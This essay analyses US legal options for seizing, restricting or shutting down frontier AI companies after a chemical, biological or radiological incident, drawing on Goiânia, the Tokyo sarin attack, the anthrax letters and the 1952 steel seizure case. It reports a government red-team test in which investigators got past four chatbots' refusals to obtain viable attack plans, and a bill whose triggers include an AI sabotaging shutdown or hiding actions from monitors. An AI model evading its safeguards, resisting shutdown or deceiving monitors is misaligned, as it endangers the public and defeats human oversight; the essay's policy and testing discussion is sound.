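# Government seizure or shutdown of frontier AI companies after a chemical, biological or radiological incident

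## The incident, the three possible orders and who would give them

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The question is what a government could order such a company to do after a chemical, biological or radiological (CBR) incident linked to one of its models, and whether courts would uphold the order if the company challenged it. A CBR incident is a harmful release, deliberate or accidental, of a toxic chemical, a pathogen or radioactive material. The relevant law is mostly American because these companies are American. As of late 2026, Congress has passed no statute for this situation, so the US government would have to rely on laws written for war, trade and industrial supply.

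"Linked" could mean that a model supplied a step the attacker could not have managed alone, or only that the police found a chat history on a laptop. Investigators need time for attribution, which means finding out who caused the incident and whether a model helped them, and a President under pressure may well act before they finish.

Pressure for an order could follow either a mass-casualty event or a mass-panic event. In a mass-casualty event, many people die, and the government's lawyers can cite the deaths to defend the order. In a mass-panic event, few or no people die, but hospitals fill with people who fear exposure and the public demands action. An order would be harder to defend after a mass panic, because public alarm is not itself a legal power, but it may be no less likely. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll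 in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will "someday destroy humanity", and half wanted a pause in development. It is a reasonable guess that a public this worried would not need many deaths before it called for a shutdown.

### What there is to seize or switch off

A frontier AI company's most valuable asset is the files that hold its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original.

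AI companies train and run large models on clusters of specialised chips, which they often rent from other firms. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an analysis of how far each government might go, describes the leading laboratories as embedded in cloud contracts, chip purchases, energy deals and a competitive market for researchers. Officials who occupied a company's headquarters might therefore control its offices and payroll while the model kept running in another firm's data centre. The staff could also resign. The government is itself a customer, and Anthropic had already put its Claude models into classified government systems before it fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026.

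Which orders can work on a model depends on how people reach it. A hosted model runs on servers that the developer owns or rents from a cloud company, and users reach it over the internet. Every request passes through those servers, so the developer can refuse a request, close an account or stop serving the model altogether. The developer may also hold records that investigators want.

Anyone can download, copy and run the weights of an open-weight model, so once copies have spread, taking down the developer's download page would change very little. Officials could still put pressure on those who host large models, because the biggest ones need more computing power than most private users own. A cloud company would probably obey an order to stop hosting a named model, but the order would mostly affect law-abiding customers. It would miss smaller models on private machines and anything on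 a server abroad. The government would have the same problem if someone stole the weights of a hosted model.

### Takeover, publication ban, shutdown

A takeover, or seizure, puts the company or its property under government control without the owner's consent, temporarily or permanently. The government can nationalise the company, which transfers ownership to the state, or place it in conservatorship, in which a government-appointed manager runs the company while its shares still exist. The purpose is to take decisions away from the existing managers. A government might want that because it distrusts them, wants to secure the weights and records before anyone moves or deletes them, or needs the model to keep running for some users but not others.

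An analysis in the Cairo Review predicts that if Washington takes over AI companies outright, it will do so in stages, starting with reporting and testing, then conditions on who may use a model and whether its weights may leave the building, then government-directed capacity and secure facilities. Full nationalisation becomes a serious option only if those stages fall short or a crisis intervenes. The analysis also lists obstacles that would slow a takeover, including disputes over compensation, liability and intellectual property. A CBR incident could lead the government to skip the earlier stages, but those disputes would remain.

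*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers the most extreme version, in which the government brings the development of the most advanced AI into a single project under its direct control. The paper claims only that it "may be possible" to do this under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute. The DPA lets the President put government orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and the executive can use it to compel companies to accept contracts. It is not obvious that these powers would also let the government replace a company's directors.

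A publication ban forbids a developer from releasing a model's weights, so that a hosted or unreleased model does not become open-weight. It is close to useless after the weights are released. If the attackers used a model that was already open, a ban could only prevent the release of later ones. A ban also faces a constitutional objection that the other orders mostly avoid. American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech before publication, though whether model weights count as speech is disputed.

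A shutdown order requires a company to stop serving a hosted model, to keep the same attackers, or imitators, from using it while investigators work out what happened. The shutdown can be partial, and the fullest design for a graduated version is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical capability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

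Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Secretary of Homeland Security would first determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary could then order the company to limit access, cut the computing power behind the model or disable a single capability, or order a full shutdown if the danger warranted it. The company would carry out the order itself, preserve the weights and operating records, and confirm that it had complied. Officials could check by audit or inspection but would have no direct access to the servers.

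The bill fits a CBR incident badly, because its sponsors had in mind AI systems that escape human control. The triggers that Anadolu lists include a system that sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from monitors or pursues a goal its developer never intended. Another is unintended AI conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. A person's use of a working model to prepare an attack does not clearly meet any of these tests. Government lawyers could argue that the model's help was unintended conduct, since the developer had tried to make it refuse. The company would answer that a person decided to kill people and that the model never escaped human control. A mass-panic event that killed fewer than ten people might still meet the damage test, since a frightened city can lose $100 million quickly, but the government would have to show that the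 AI caused the loss.

The bill would also miss many open-weight models. It covers a system only if developing it used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, and the company operates the system, offers it as a service and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The bill would not cover a developer that publishes a model's weights but doesn't host the model.

### The President's own power, borrowed power and the courts

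An order needs a legal source. The Constitution gives the President some powers directly, such as command of the armed forces and the conduct of diplomacy, but it does not mention taking over a company. Most presidential orders in domestic affairs rest on statutes, in which Congress grants a power and specifies which official may use it, after what finding, against whom and for how long.

When the government bases an order on a statute, the judge reads the text and decides whether the order fits. When it relies on the President's own power, it has to persuade the judge that the Constitution permits the act without authorization from Congress, which is hard to do for private property inside the United States. Government lawyers therefore look for a statute first, even an awkward one. The June 2026 order that took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model offline used export-control law. Rozenshtein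 (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged that authority plausible but found the facts murky.

A company that wants to resist sues in federal court. Suing does not by itself suspend the government's action, so the company also asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that halts it while the case continues. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the company must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair, that the balance of hardships favours it and that an injunction would serve the public interest. If that is too slow, a judge can grant a temporary restraining order within days or hours. Either side can appeal an injunction.

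After a mass-casualty event, the last two parts of that test would strongly favor the government, because few judges would want to switch a suspect model back on while people were dying. The first part depends much less on the number of dead, because deaths do not change what orders the statute allows, though they may well lead a judge to read it generously. A mass-panic event would help the government less on every part. Courts have already shown some willingness to rule against the government in this field. A federal judge found the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic likely unlawful, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful*.

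### Who decides in Washington

No single office is responsible for deciding whether a frontier model stays online. There are only voluntary arrangements and a coordinating body that has not yet reported, and control of Congress is about to change.

President Trump signed the first of the voluntary arrangements, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several departments to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

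The order has an obvious gap for CBR incidents, because the benchmark measures only cyber capability. A model highly capable in biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The order also creates no power to stop a release. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, though this leaves officials' powers under other laws intact. The Fable 5 order came ten days later and bypassed the voluntary scheme altogether. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece in Transformer, criticises it for this.

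The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six AI companies signed on 29 September, covers biology and chemistry. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a single page with four layers of control. The companies promise to monitor their models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, to keep an internal team that checks the monitoring, to hire an independent outside auditor and to have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The commitments are voluntary, and the text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn them into law. After an incident, the audits might help investigators establish what a company knew, but they would not provide an order for an official to sign.

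CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that the President announced the force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. According to the Hindustan Times, its reported charter names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Its remit includes biosecurity and the water supply. It will also examine whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. Officials would badly want this information in the first hours after an attack.

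The Force has 120 days to report to the President. If the count began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. Under the reported terms, the Force coordinates and recommends, so the President or an official empowered by statute would still have to sign any order. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has objected that the initiative lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

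The Justice Department has since announced its own task force, on 5 November. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss lead it and report to Attorney General Todd Blanche. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its work as organising the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI and serving as the main point of contact with Clayton's Force. The task force matters because the department would both prosecute whoever carried out an attack and defend any order against the company.

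Congress could settle who has the authority by passing a statute, but so far it has not. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to pass a separate bill by unanimous consent. The bill would make developers install a kill switch but let the companies decide when to use it. Senator Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection defeats a unanimous consent request, so the episode shows little about how a majority would vote.

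The November elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, with a Senate majority of at least 54 to 44 and two races undecided the morning after, according to Business Standard's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*. They will control committees, subpoenas and spending bills. But Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026) notes that major bills still need 60 Senate votes, and that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats had won 237 House seats by 11 November, with 51 races uncalled. Winning all 51 would still have left them two votes short of an override in the House.

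Investigation is therefore the new majority's surest tool. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. The article says bipartisan bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act have a better chance than most of getting past a filibuster, but it predicts that comprehensive legislation will stay out of reach "absent a major AI incident". A CBR attack with a proven link to a model would be such an incident, but the first orders would go out before Congress wrote a statute.

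## How governments acted after Goiânia, the Tokyo sarin attack and the anthrax letters

The best guides to how a government behaves in the days after a chemical, biological or radiological incident are three earlier cases that didn't involve AI. Brazil dealt with a radiological accident in 1987, Japan with a nerve-agent attack in 1995 and the United States with anthrax letters in 2001. Each government acted within days of learning what it faced. Working out who was responsible took one afternoon in Brazil and nearly seven years in the United States.

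### Goiânia, 1987

At the end of 1985, a private radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia, a Brazilian city of about a million people, moved to new premises and left behind a treatment machine that contained radioactive caesium. Its licence required it to inform the National Nuclear Energy Commission, but it did not. In September 1987, two men looking for scrap took the machine's radioactive source home and broke it open. A junkyard owner bought the pieces, saw that the powder inside glowed blue and shared it with friends and relatives, some of whom rubbed it on their skin. Four people died, according to *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), the International Atomic Energy Agency's review.

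Doctors first mistook the victims' symptoms for food allergies or tropical disease. On 28 September the junkyard owner's wife, who later died, carried the remains of the source by bus to the city's public health department. The next morning a visiting physicist borrowed a radiation meter, which read full scale while he was still some way from the building. He assumed it was broken and went back for another, then arrived just in time to stop the fire brigade from throwing the source into a river.

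After that the response was quick. State officials did not believe the physicist at first, but by eight that evening they had mobilised police and civil defence forces and turned the Olympic stadium into a screening centre. The nuclear commission's first team reached the city half an hour after midnight, and within about three days officials had the main sources of exposure under control. The commission had tentatively traced the source to the clinic by telephone on the first afternoon. It had licensed the source in 1971 and so knew who was supposed to have it, but nobody keeps a comparable register for copies of an open-weight model.

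In Goiânia, far more people feared contamination than were contaminated. On 30 September residents woke to find parts of their district cordoned off without a coherent explanation, and many went to the stadium for reassurance. Over the next two months, staff at a monitoring station there screened more than 112,000 people, by the IAEA's count, and found contamination on 249. Three quarters of those screened had come unprompted because they feared radiation.

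Petterson (1988) made two field visits to Goiânia while the city was still recovering. In *The Reality of Perception*, he reports that 125,000 people were screened and that 128 of the 249 found contaminated had contamination only on their clothes. About 5,000 of the first 60,000 people in the queue had rashes, vomiting or diarrhoea, but none of those 5,000 was contaminated. A government that counted patients in the first week of such an incident could easily overestimate its size many times over, and might base its orders on that overestimate.

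The accident also hurt trade. The IAEA reports that sales of the state's main products, including cattle, cereals and cloth, fell by a quarter afterwards. Petterson reports larger falls, with the wholesale value of the state's farm output halving within two weeks and prices for its manufactured goods dropping by about 40%. His figures may be higher because he focused on the first weeks, and they come largely from interviews. Buyers were avoiding goods that nobody had shown to be contaminated. Hotels in other cities turned Goiânia residents away, and more than 8,000 people obtained official certificates that they were clean.

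Public fear also changed the government's technical decisions. Officials evacuated houses and restricted access at radiation levels roughly a tenth of the lowest in international guidance, which the IAEA attributes to political and social pressure. The strict limits contributed directly to the 3,500 cubic metres of waste from the clean-up, more than 275 lorry loads. Officials under similar pressure would probably be no more restrained with an AI model, for which no comparable measurable limit exists.

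Brazil had no need to take over the clinic. When the IAEA published its review a year later, the courts were still examining how the machine had come to be abandoned. The lasting reforms concerned the radioactive material. *Goiania's Legacy*, from the International Radiation Protection Association, lists stricter international standards for radioactive sources and a 2008 recommendation that the US government promote safer substitutes for caesium chloride, the powder that had spread so easily.

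### Tokyo, 1995

On 20 March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a religious movement that had built its own chemical weapons plant, released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. At least 13 people died. About 5,500 went to hospital. Roughly a thousand of them had moderate or severe poisoning, but most were frightened or only slightly hurt.

Two days later some 2,500 police officers raided Aum's premises. The police had been planning a raid before the attack and went in with a warrant for a kidnapping, so the timing does not show that they identified the attackers quickly. They arrested Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, on 16 May. The police had done much worse after Aum's earlier sarin attack, which killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. They searched the home of Yoshiyuki Kono, a local man who had raised the alarm and whose wife was badly injured, and newspapers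 treated him as the culprit for months.

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed two laws within about a month of the subway attack. One banned chemical weapons and required companies that handle certain chemicals to obtain permits or report their activities. Japan needed such a law anyway to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. The other law made it a crime to make, possess or release sarin and similar substances.

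Action against Aum as an organisation took longer because it went through the courts. Prosecutors and the Tokyo government applied for its dissolution under the Religious Corporations Act, which allowed courts to dissolve a religious corporation that had broken the law and clearly done serious harm to public welfare. The Tokyo District Court ordered the dissolution on 30 October 1995. The Supreme Court upheld the order in January 1996, reasoning that it removed Aum's legal status without forbidding anyone to practise the religion. Aum lost its corporate privileges and then, in bankruptcy, its property, but many of its members carried on.

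In July 1996 the government's security agency went further and applied for an order under the Anti-Subversive Activities Act of 1952 that would have banned members from acting for Aum at all. An independent commission refused on 31 January 1997. The statute required sufficient reason to believe that Aum would commit violent subversive acts in future, and by then its leaders were in custody and it was bankrupt. The commission did not treat the severity of the attack as enough to meet that test. In December 1999 the Diet passed a new law, written with Aum in mind, which permitted surveillance and inspection of groups that had committed indiscriminate mass murder.

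Japan refused to apply the drastic statute to Aum even though Aum had carried out one of the worst peacetime chemical attacks on civilians. That refusal is the most useful part of the Japanese case for anyone considering a takeover of an AI company. A frontier AI company would have a stronger defence than Aum because it would not be the attacker. Its position would be closer to that of a firm whose chemicals ended up in the sarin, and Japan dealt with such firms through permits and reporting.

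### The anthrax letters, 2001

In September and October 2001, soon after the US government closed the country's airspace in response to the 9/11 hijackings, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. More than 30,000 people who might have been exposed started taking antibiotics, and the authorities closed a Senate office building for about three months.

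The FBI took years to name a culprit and spent much of that time pursuing the wrong man. In August 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft publicly called Steven Hatfill, who had once worked at an army laboratory, a "person of interest". Hatfill had no part in the attack, and in 2008 the government settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million. By then investigators had turned to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the same laboratory, who killed himself that July before prosecutors could charge him. The Justice Department announced the next month that Ivins had acted alone, but no court ever tested the evidence. A 2011 National Research Council review of the FBI's laboratory work concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from.

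The most forceful move against a company targeted Bayer, which held the US patent on ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic approved for inhaled anthrax. Politicians worried about the drug's price and supply. Section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code lets the government use a patented invention, or have a contractor make it, without the owner's permission. The owner can sue for reasonable compensation but cannot get an injunction to stop the use. Health Secretary Tommy Thompson first doubted that he could override the patent, then threatened to buy from generic manufacturers if Bayer did not lower its price. On 24 October, within three weeks of the first anthrax death, Bayer agreed to sell the government 100 million tablets at 95 cents each instead of $1.77.

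The threat was enough because Bayer could expect to lose and was unlikely to want a public fight over an antibiotic during an anthrax scare. Most AI companies also sell to the government and would face similar pressure. Section 1498 would be much less useful to the government against them. It lets the government use patented inventions and copyrighted works, but a hosted model's weights are a secret file, and the government would need some other power to make the company hand them over.

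As in Brazil, the lasting legislation followed the dangerous material. A 2002 statute made laboratories that hold listed pathogens register with the federal government.

### Tracing an attack to a model

In an AI case, investigators would have to identify the attacker and determine the model's role. The Hatfill case suggests that officials may at first be wrong about either.

The evidence available depends largely on which model the attacker used. The developer of a hosted model normally has an account name, payment details, network addresses and conversation text, for as long as its retention rules specify. Once investigators have a suspect, they can ask for that person's account records. Without a suspect, the company could search for everyone who asked about the agent used, but the results would include students, doctors and legitimate researchers.

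Even a flagged account can be hard to interpret. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) mentions five cases of biological misuse that Anthropic disclosed this year. Anthropic banned the accounts. One case involved a researcher studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals, a question someone could ask either to prevent a pandemic or to start one.

An attacker who ran an open-weight model on a private computer would leave no conversation log with the model's developer. Investigators would have only what they could recover from the machine, which a careful attacker would have wiped. If the attacker rented a server, the cloud company might have billing records but no conversations. If an attacker used an open-weight model for the hard parts and a hosted one for a few trivial questions, the evidence would point mainly to the hosted model, and the government might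 direct its order at that model's developer.

A covert test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, gives some idea of the record that users of hosted models leave. In spring 2026 its staff posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and sought help with fictional attacks. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company later reviewed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO and counted about a third that had received harmless answers, a third that had been refused and the rest that had been redirected to something safer. A company could review a user's prompts with the FBI in the same way once it knew which account to examine.

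According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether these were safety measures or errors. After a real attack, missing chat records could look like a cover-up.

### How much models help

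The hardest thing to establish would be how much the model helped the attacker beyond what they could have managed without it, which researchers call "uplift". A complete chat log would show that the attacker asked and the model answered, but the attacker might have found the same information in a library, so neither a court nor an official can judge uplift from the log alone.

GAO's report, published on 18 November 2026, describes a test in which investigators gave two chatbots a bombing scenario and two others an attack on the electrical grid. Neither scenario involved chemical, biological or radiological weapons. All four chatbots refused at first, but the investigators got past the safeguards every time and had usable information from each in less than 12 hours. GAO judged the resulting plans "largely viable", and Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror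 attacks in hours* (2026) reports that a bomb squad commander confirmed an explosive design would have worked. The plans also contained mistakes, such as inaccurate maps and an attack date that did not match any scheduled event.

Anthropic rightly objected that GAO had not compared the chatbots with a baseline, such as people using only a search engine, and so had not measured uplift. GAO conceded that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. It also accepted that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The investigators had based the plans on the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate these.

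The test showed that a determined user could get past the refusals of four consumer products as they stood in spring 2026. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) describes those refusals as one of several defences and warns that most of the others are unfinished. OpenAI says its newer GPT-6 Astra model generally refused more of the same requests, though nobody outside the company has verified this.

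Politicians may act before there is a baseline. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the test, will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, and she has said one of its first hearings will be on AI safety. If a CBR incident followed, supporters of a shutdown would surely cite GAO's findings, even though the test involved no pathogen, toxic chemical or radioactive source.

A randomised trial in biology had the baseline that GAO lacked. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading chatbots of mid-2025, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The participants worked without guidance on separate tasks that together stood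 in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus that researchers routinely work with.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with chatbots did (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

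The chatbot group did somewhat better on the smaller measures. For growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the chatbot group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that a chatbot made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

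I don't read the headline result as proof that chatbots are harmless, and neither do Hong and colleagues. They warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case. They had planned for about 19% of the internet group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The participants were beginners with four hours' training in using chatbots, and the models are now more than a year old. One of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an AI industry body, though the funders had no authority over the design.

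Both sides could use the trial in a lawsuit over a seizure or shutdown. The company would point out that five people finished with only the internet, so an attacker could have succeeded without a model's help. The government would answer that an average over 77 beginners is weak evidence about one attacker, who may have been more skilled and patient and had a newer model. Both arguments are reasonable, so a dispute over how much a model helped in a particular attack could easily outlast the emergency.

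### When should a government act?

If attribution will come late, governments can agree in advance on what evidence should prompt which action. Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, recalls how this worked in 2023, when H5N1 infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to mobilize the government and brief the President immediately. Panjabi advised him to wait because officials had already agreed that sustained transmission between people would signal a possible pandemic, and the data did not show it.

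He proposes three such signs for AI and biology and attaches an action to each:

| Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent evaluators test models before release |
| Someone orders an AI-generated genetic sequence of concern from a supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers of biological design tools build in watermarks and tracing |
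| AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | DNA suppliers and automated laboratories face wider screening |

A trial like Hong and colleagues' could detect the third sign, but their results for mid-2025 models do not show it. The second sign is easier to observe, if suppliers look for it.

Panjabi contrasts his list with a warning from Bill Gates, who says AI passed several dangerous thresholds this year and worries most about whether it can design a weapon that could kill millions. Panjabi agrees that AI crossed a line, but argues that nothing followed because nobody had decided what should happen when it did. He also thinks the ability to carry out a design in a laboratory matters more than the design itself.

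His signs are meant to come before an attack, and none of the paired actions is an order to seize or shut down anything, so they would be of limited use to a President deciding what to do on the second day of an epidemic. A trigger for that moment has to be based on harm, as in the AI Kill Switch Act, which would set thresholds of ten deaths or $100 million in damage. On those numbers alone, the Tokyo attack would qualify because of its death toll. The anthrax letters killed too few people, but would qualify because cleaning up the contaminated buildings cost more than $100 million. Goiânia caused the widest panic of the three but might have met neither threshold. Four people died, and Petterson put the loss in officially recorded sales at perhaps $20 million, although he thought unrecorded losses were several times larger.

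An incident can meet a harm threshold within hours, but that doesn't establish which company, if any, officials should act against. Waiting for firm attribution would protect innocent companies, but it would leave a dangerous model online for months if the model had helped cause the incident. The sensible compromise is to require stronger evidence for more severe orders. Restricting one capability for a week might need only a plausible link between the incident and a model, while a takeover should need proof.

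Requiring a company to preserve its records should take less evidence than any other measure, because the burden on the company is small and lost records could be gone permanently. Federal law already requires providers of electronic communications and remote computing services to keep existing records for 90 days at the government's request, while investigators seek a warrant or other legal process. It is debatable whether a chatbot company counts as such a provider, but a company would be unwise to contest the point in the week of an attack.

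## The steel mills of 1952: seizing companies with and without a statute

A takeover needs stronger legal support than the other orders, and the main American precedent went against the government. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that President Harry Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills, even though American troops were fighting in Korea and a strike was hours away when he acted. Earlier seizures of railways, telephone companies and a mail-order retailer withstood legal challenges better, mostly because Congress had authorised them first.

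### Truman's order and the 55 days in court

The steel companies and their workers' union could not agree on a new contract for 1952. Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, which could recommend terms but not impose them. In March the union accepted the Board's terms and the companies rejected them. The union then called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

A few hours before the deadline, Truman signed Executive Order 10340, directing the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the mills and keep them running. A Truman Library photograph caption (1952) gives the number of companies as 74, while the encyclopedia entry *Executive Order 10340 (1952)* gives 87. In his address that evening, Truman argued that soldiers in combat needed weapons and that the atomic energy programme needed steel (Truman Library, 1952). He had some reason to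 expect the seizure to stand, since by the Independent Institute's count he had seized 28 other industrial properties in labour disputes between April 1945 and August 1946, when a wartime seizure law was still in force.

Daily life in the mills barely changed. Sawyer called on each company's president to stay on as operating manager for the United States. The managers kept collecting and spending money in the company's name, and could still pay dividends. Sawyer gained the power to set pay and working conditions, which was what the owners were fighting over. The owners obeyed under protest and sued.

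A President could take over an AI company in the same way, by making its chief executive the government's manager. That would be fast, and the government would not have to find officials who could run a frontier model. It would work for an order the managers were willing to carry out, such as blocking certain biology questions for a month, but it would be little use if the President had taken over the company because he distrusted them.

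The steel companies' lawyers went to court that night. On 9 April a district judge refused them a temporary restraining order. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the same day and wrote again on 21 April, but Congress took no action. On 30 April another judge, David Pine, granted a preliminary injunction, but the court of appeals suspended it the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May, heard argument on 12 and 13 May and ruled on 2 June. Truman gave the mills back, and the workers struck for 53 days.

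Fifty-five days is very quick for a case that goes to the Supreme Court, but the government held the mills throughout. An AI company that got its servers back after a similar seizure could never be sure that nobody had kept a copy of the weights, a risk the steel companies did not face. The Supreme Court let the government keep the mills during the case but barred Sawyer from changing pay or working conditions unless the companies and the union agreed. A judge could similarly leave officials in control of an AI company's servers but forbid them to copy the weights.

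Government lawyers argued that the steel companies needed no injunction because they could sue for compensation later. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because its earlier decisions made it doubtful that an owner could recover in the Court of Claims for a seizure that officials had no authority to make, and because the harm to a running business would be hard to measure. An AI company could make both arguments, and its researchers and customers might leave within weeks.

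### Six votes for different reasons

Hugo Black's short opinion for the Court held that a President's power to seize property had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met those conditions. Its lawyers had dismissed the procedure in one of the two, the DPA, as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Congress had also considered and rejected a power to seize strike-bound plants in 1947, when it wrote the Taft-Hartley Act on labour disputes. Black further held that a President's constitutional command of the armed forces did not entitle him to take private property at home to keep a labour dispute from stopping production.

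The other five justices in the majority each wrote separately, and most were less absolute. Fisher, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, notes that only Black and William Douglas insisted on specific authority in a statute or the Constitution. Douglas argued that seizing a plant is a taking, that the Fifth Amendment requires compensation for it, and that only Congress can raise the money to pay. This argument has lost some of its force because Congress set up a permanent fund in 1956 to pay court judgments against the government.

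Harold Burton wrote that the strike was not comparable to "an imminent invasion or threatened attack", and left open what a President could do in those situations. Tom Clark thought that if Congress had set no procedure, the President's power would depend on how serious the emergency was. Felix Frankfurter declined to consider whether a President could order a brief seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. The three dissenters would have upheld Truman's order.

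Clark and the three dissenters thought a grave enough emergency could justify a seizure on which Congress had been silent, and Burton and Frankfurter did not rule it out. A nerve-agent attack with further releases expected is much closer than a pay dispute to the threatened attack Burton mentioned. These reservations don't bind judges today, but government lawyers would be foolish to ignore them. The lawyers could limit a takeover to a few days, tie it to a continuing danger and have it expire unless Congress voted to extend it.

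### Where an AI company would fall in Jackson's scheme

Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has had more influence than Black's. Jackson judged a President's act by what Congress had done about the subject. The Supreme Court relied on his opinion in 1981, in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, when it upheld orders that carried out the settlement of the Iran hostage crisis, and has returned to it since.

| What Congress has done | The President's power, in Jackson's view | An AI seizure that would fit |
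|---|---|---|
| Authorised the act, expressly or by implication | At its greatest, and a challenger has a heavy burden | A developer refuses a valid order for the armed forces, and the President takes its facility under the statute that provides for this |
| Neither granted nor denied the power | Uncertain, a "zone of twilight" where events may decide | An attack is under way, and the President takes control of a developer's servers without citing a statute |
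| Expressly or implicitly opposed the act | At its "lowest ebb": only powers that Congress cannot take away | Congress has enacted a shutdown procedure that leaves the developer in control, and the President seizes the company anyway |

Jackson put the steel seizure in the bottom row. Congress had already provided for seizing plants that failed to fill government orders, condemning property the government needed and delaying strikes that endangered the country. Truman had used none of those procedures.

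An AI company would argue that its own seizure also belonged in the bottom row, because Congress has already legislated on seizing industry, keeping two narrow statutes and letting a broader one lapse. The government would reply that those laws exist to obtain goods for the armed forces, and that Congress has never decided how to stop a dangerous model. The company probably has the better argument if officials want to run its whole business, because Congress has regulated that kind of seizure for more than a century. The government has a respectable case if it only wants custody of particular servers for a few days while an attack continues.

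The number of deaths matters most in the middle row. Clark's test of gravity would favour a President who acted during a mass-casualty event, but the government would struggle to meet it after a mass panic with few deaths. In the bottom row, even a very high death toll would help him little, because he could use only powers that Congress cannot restrict.

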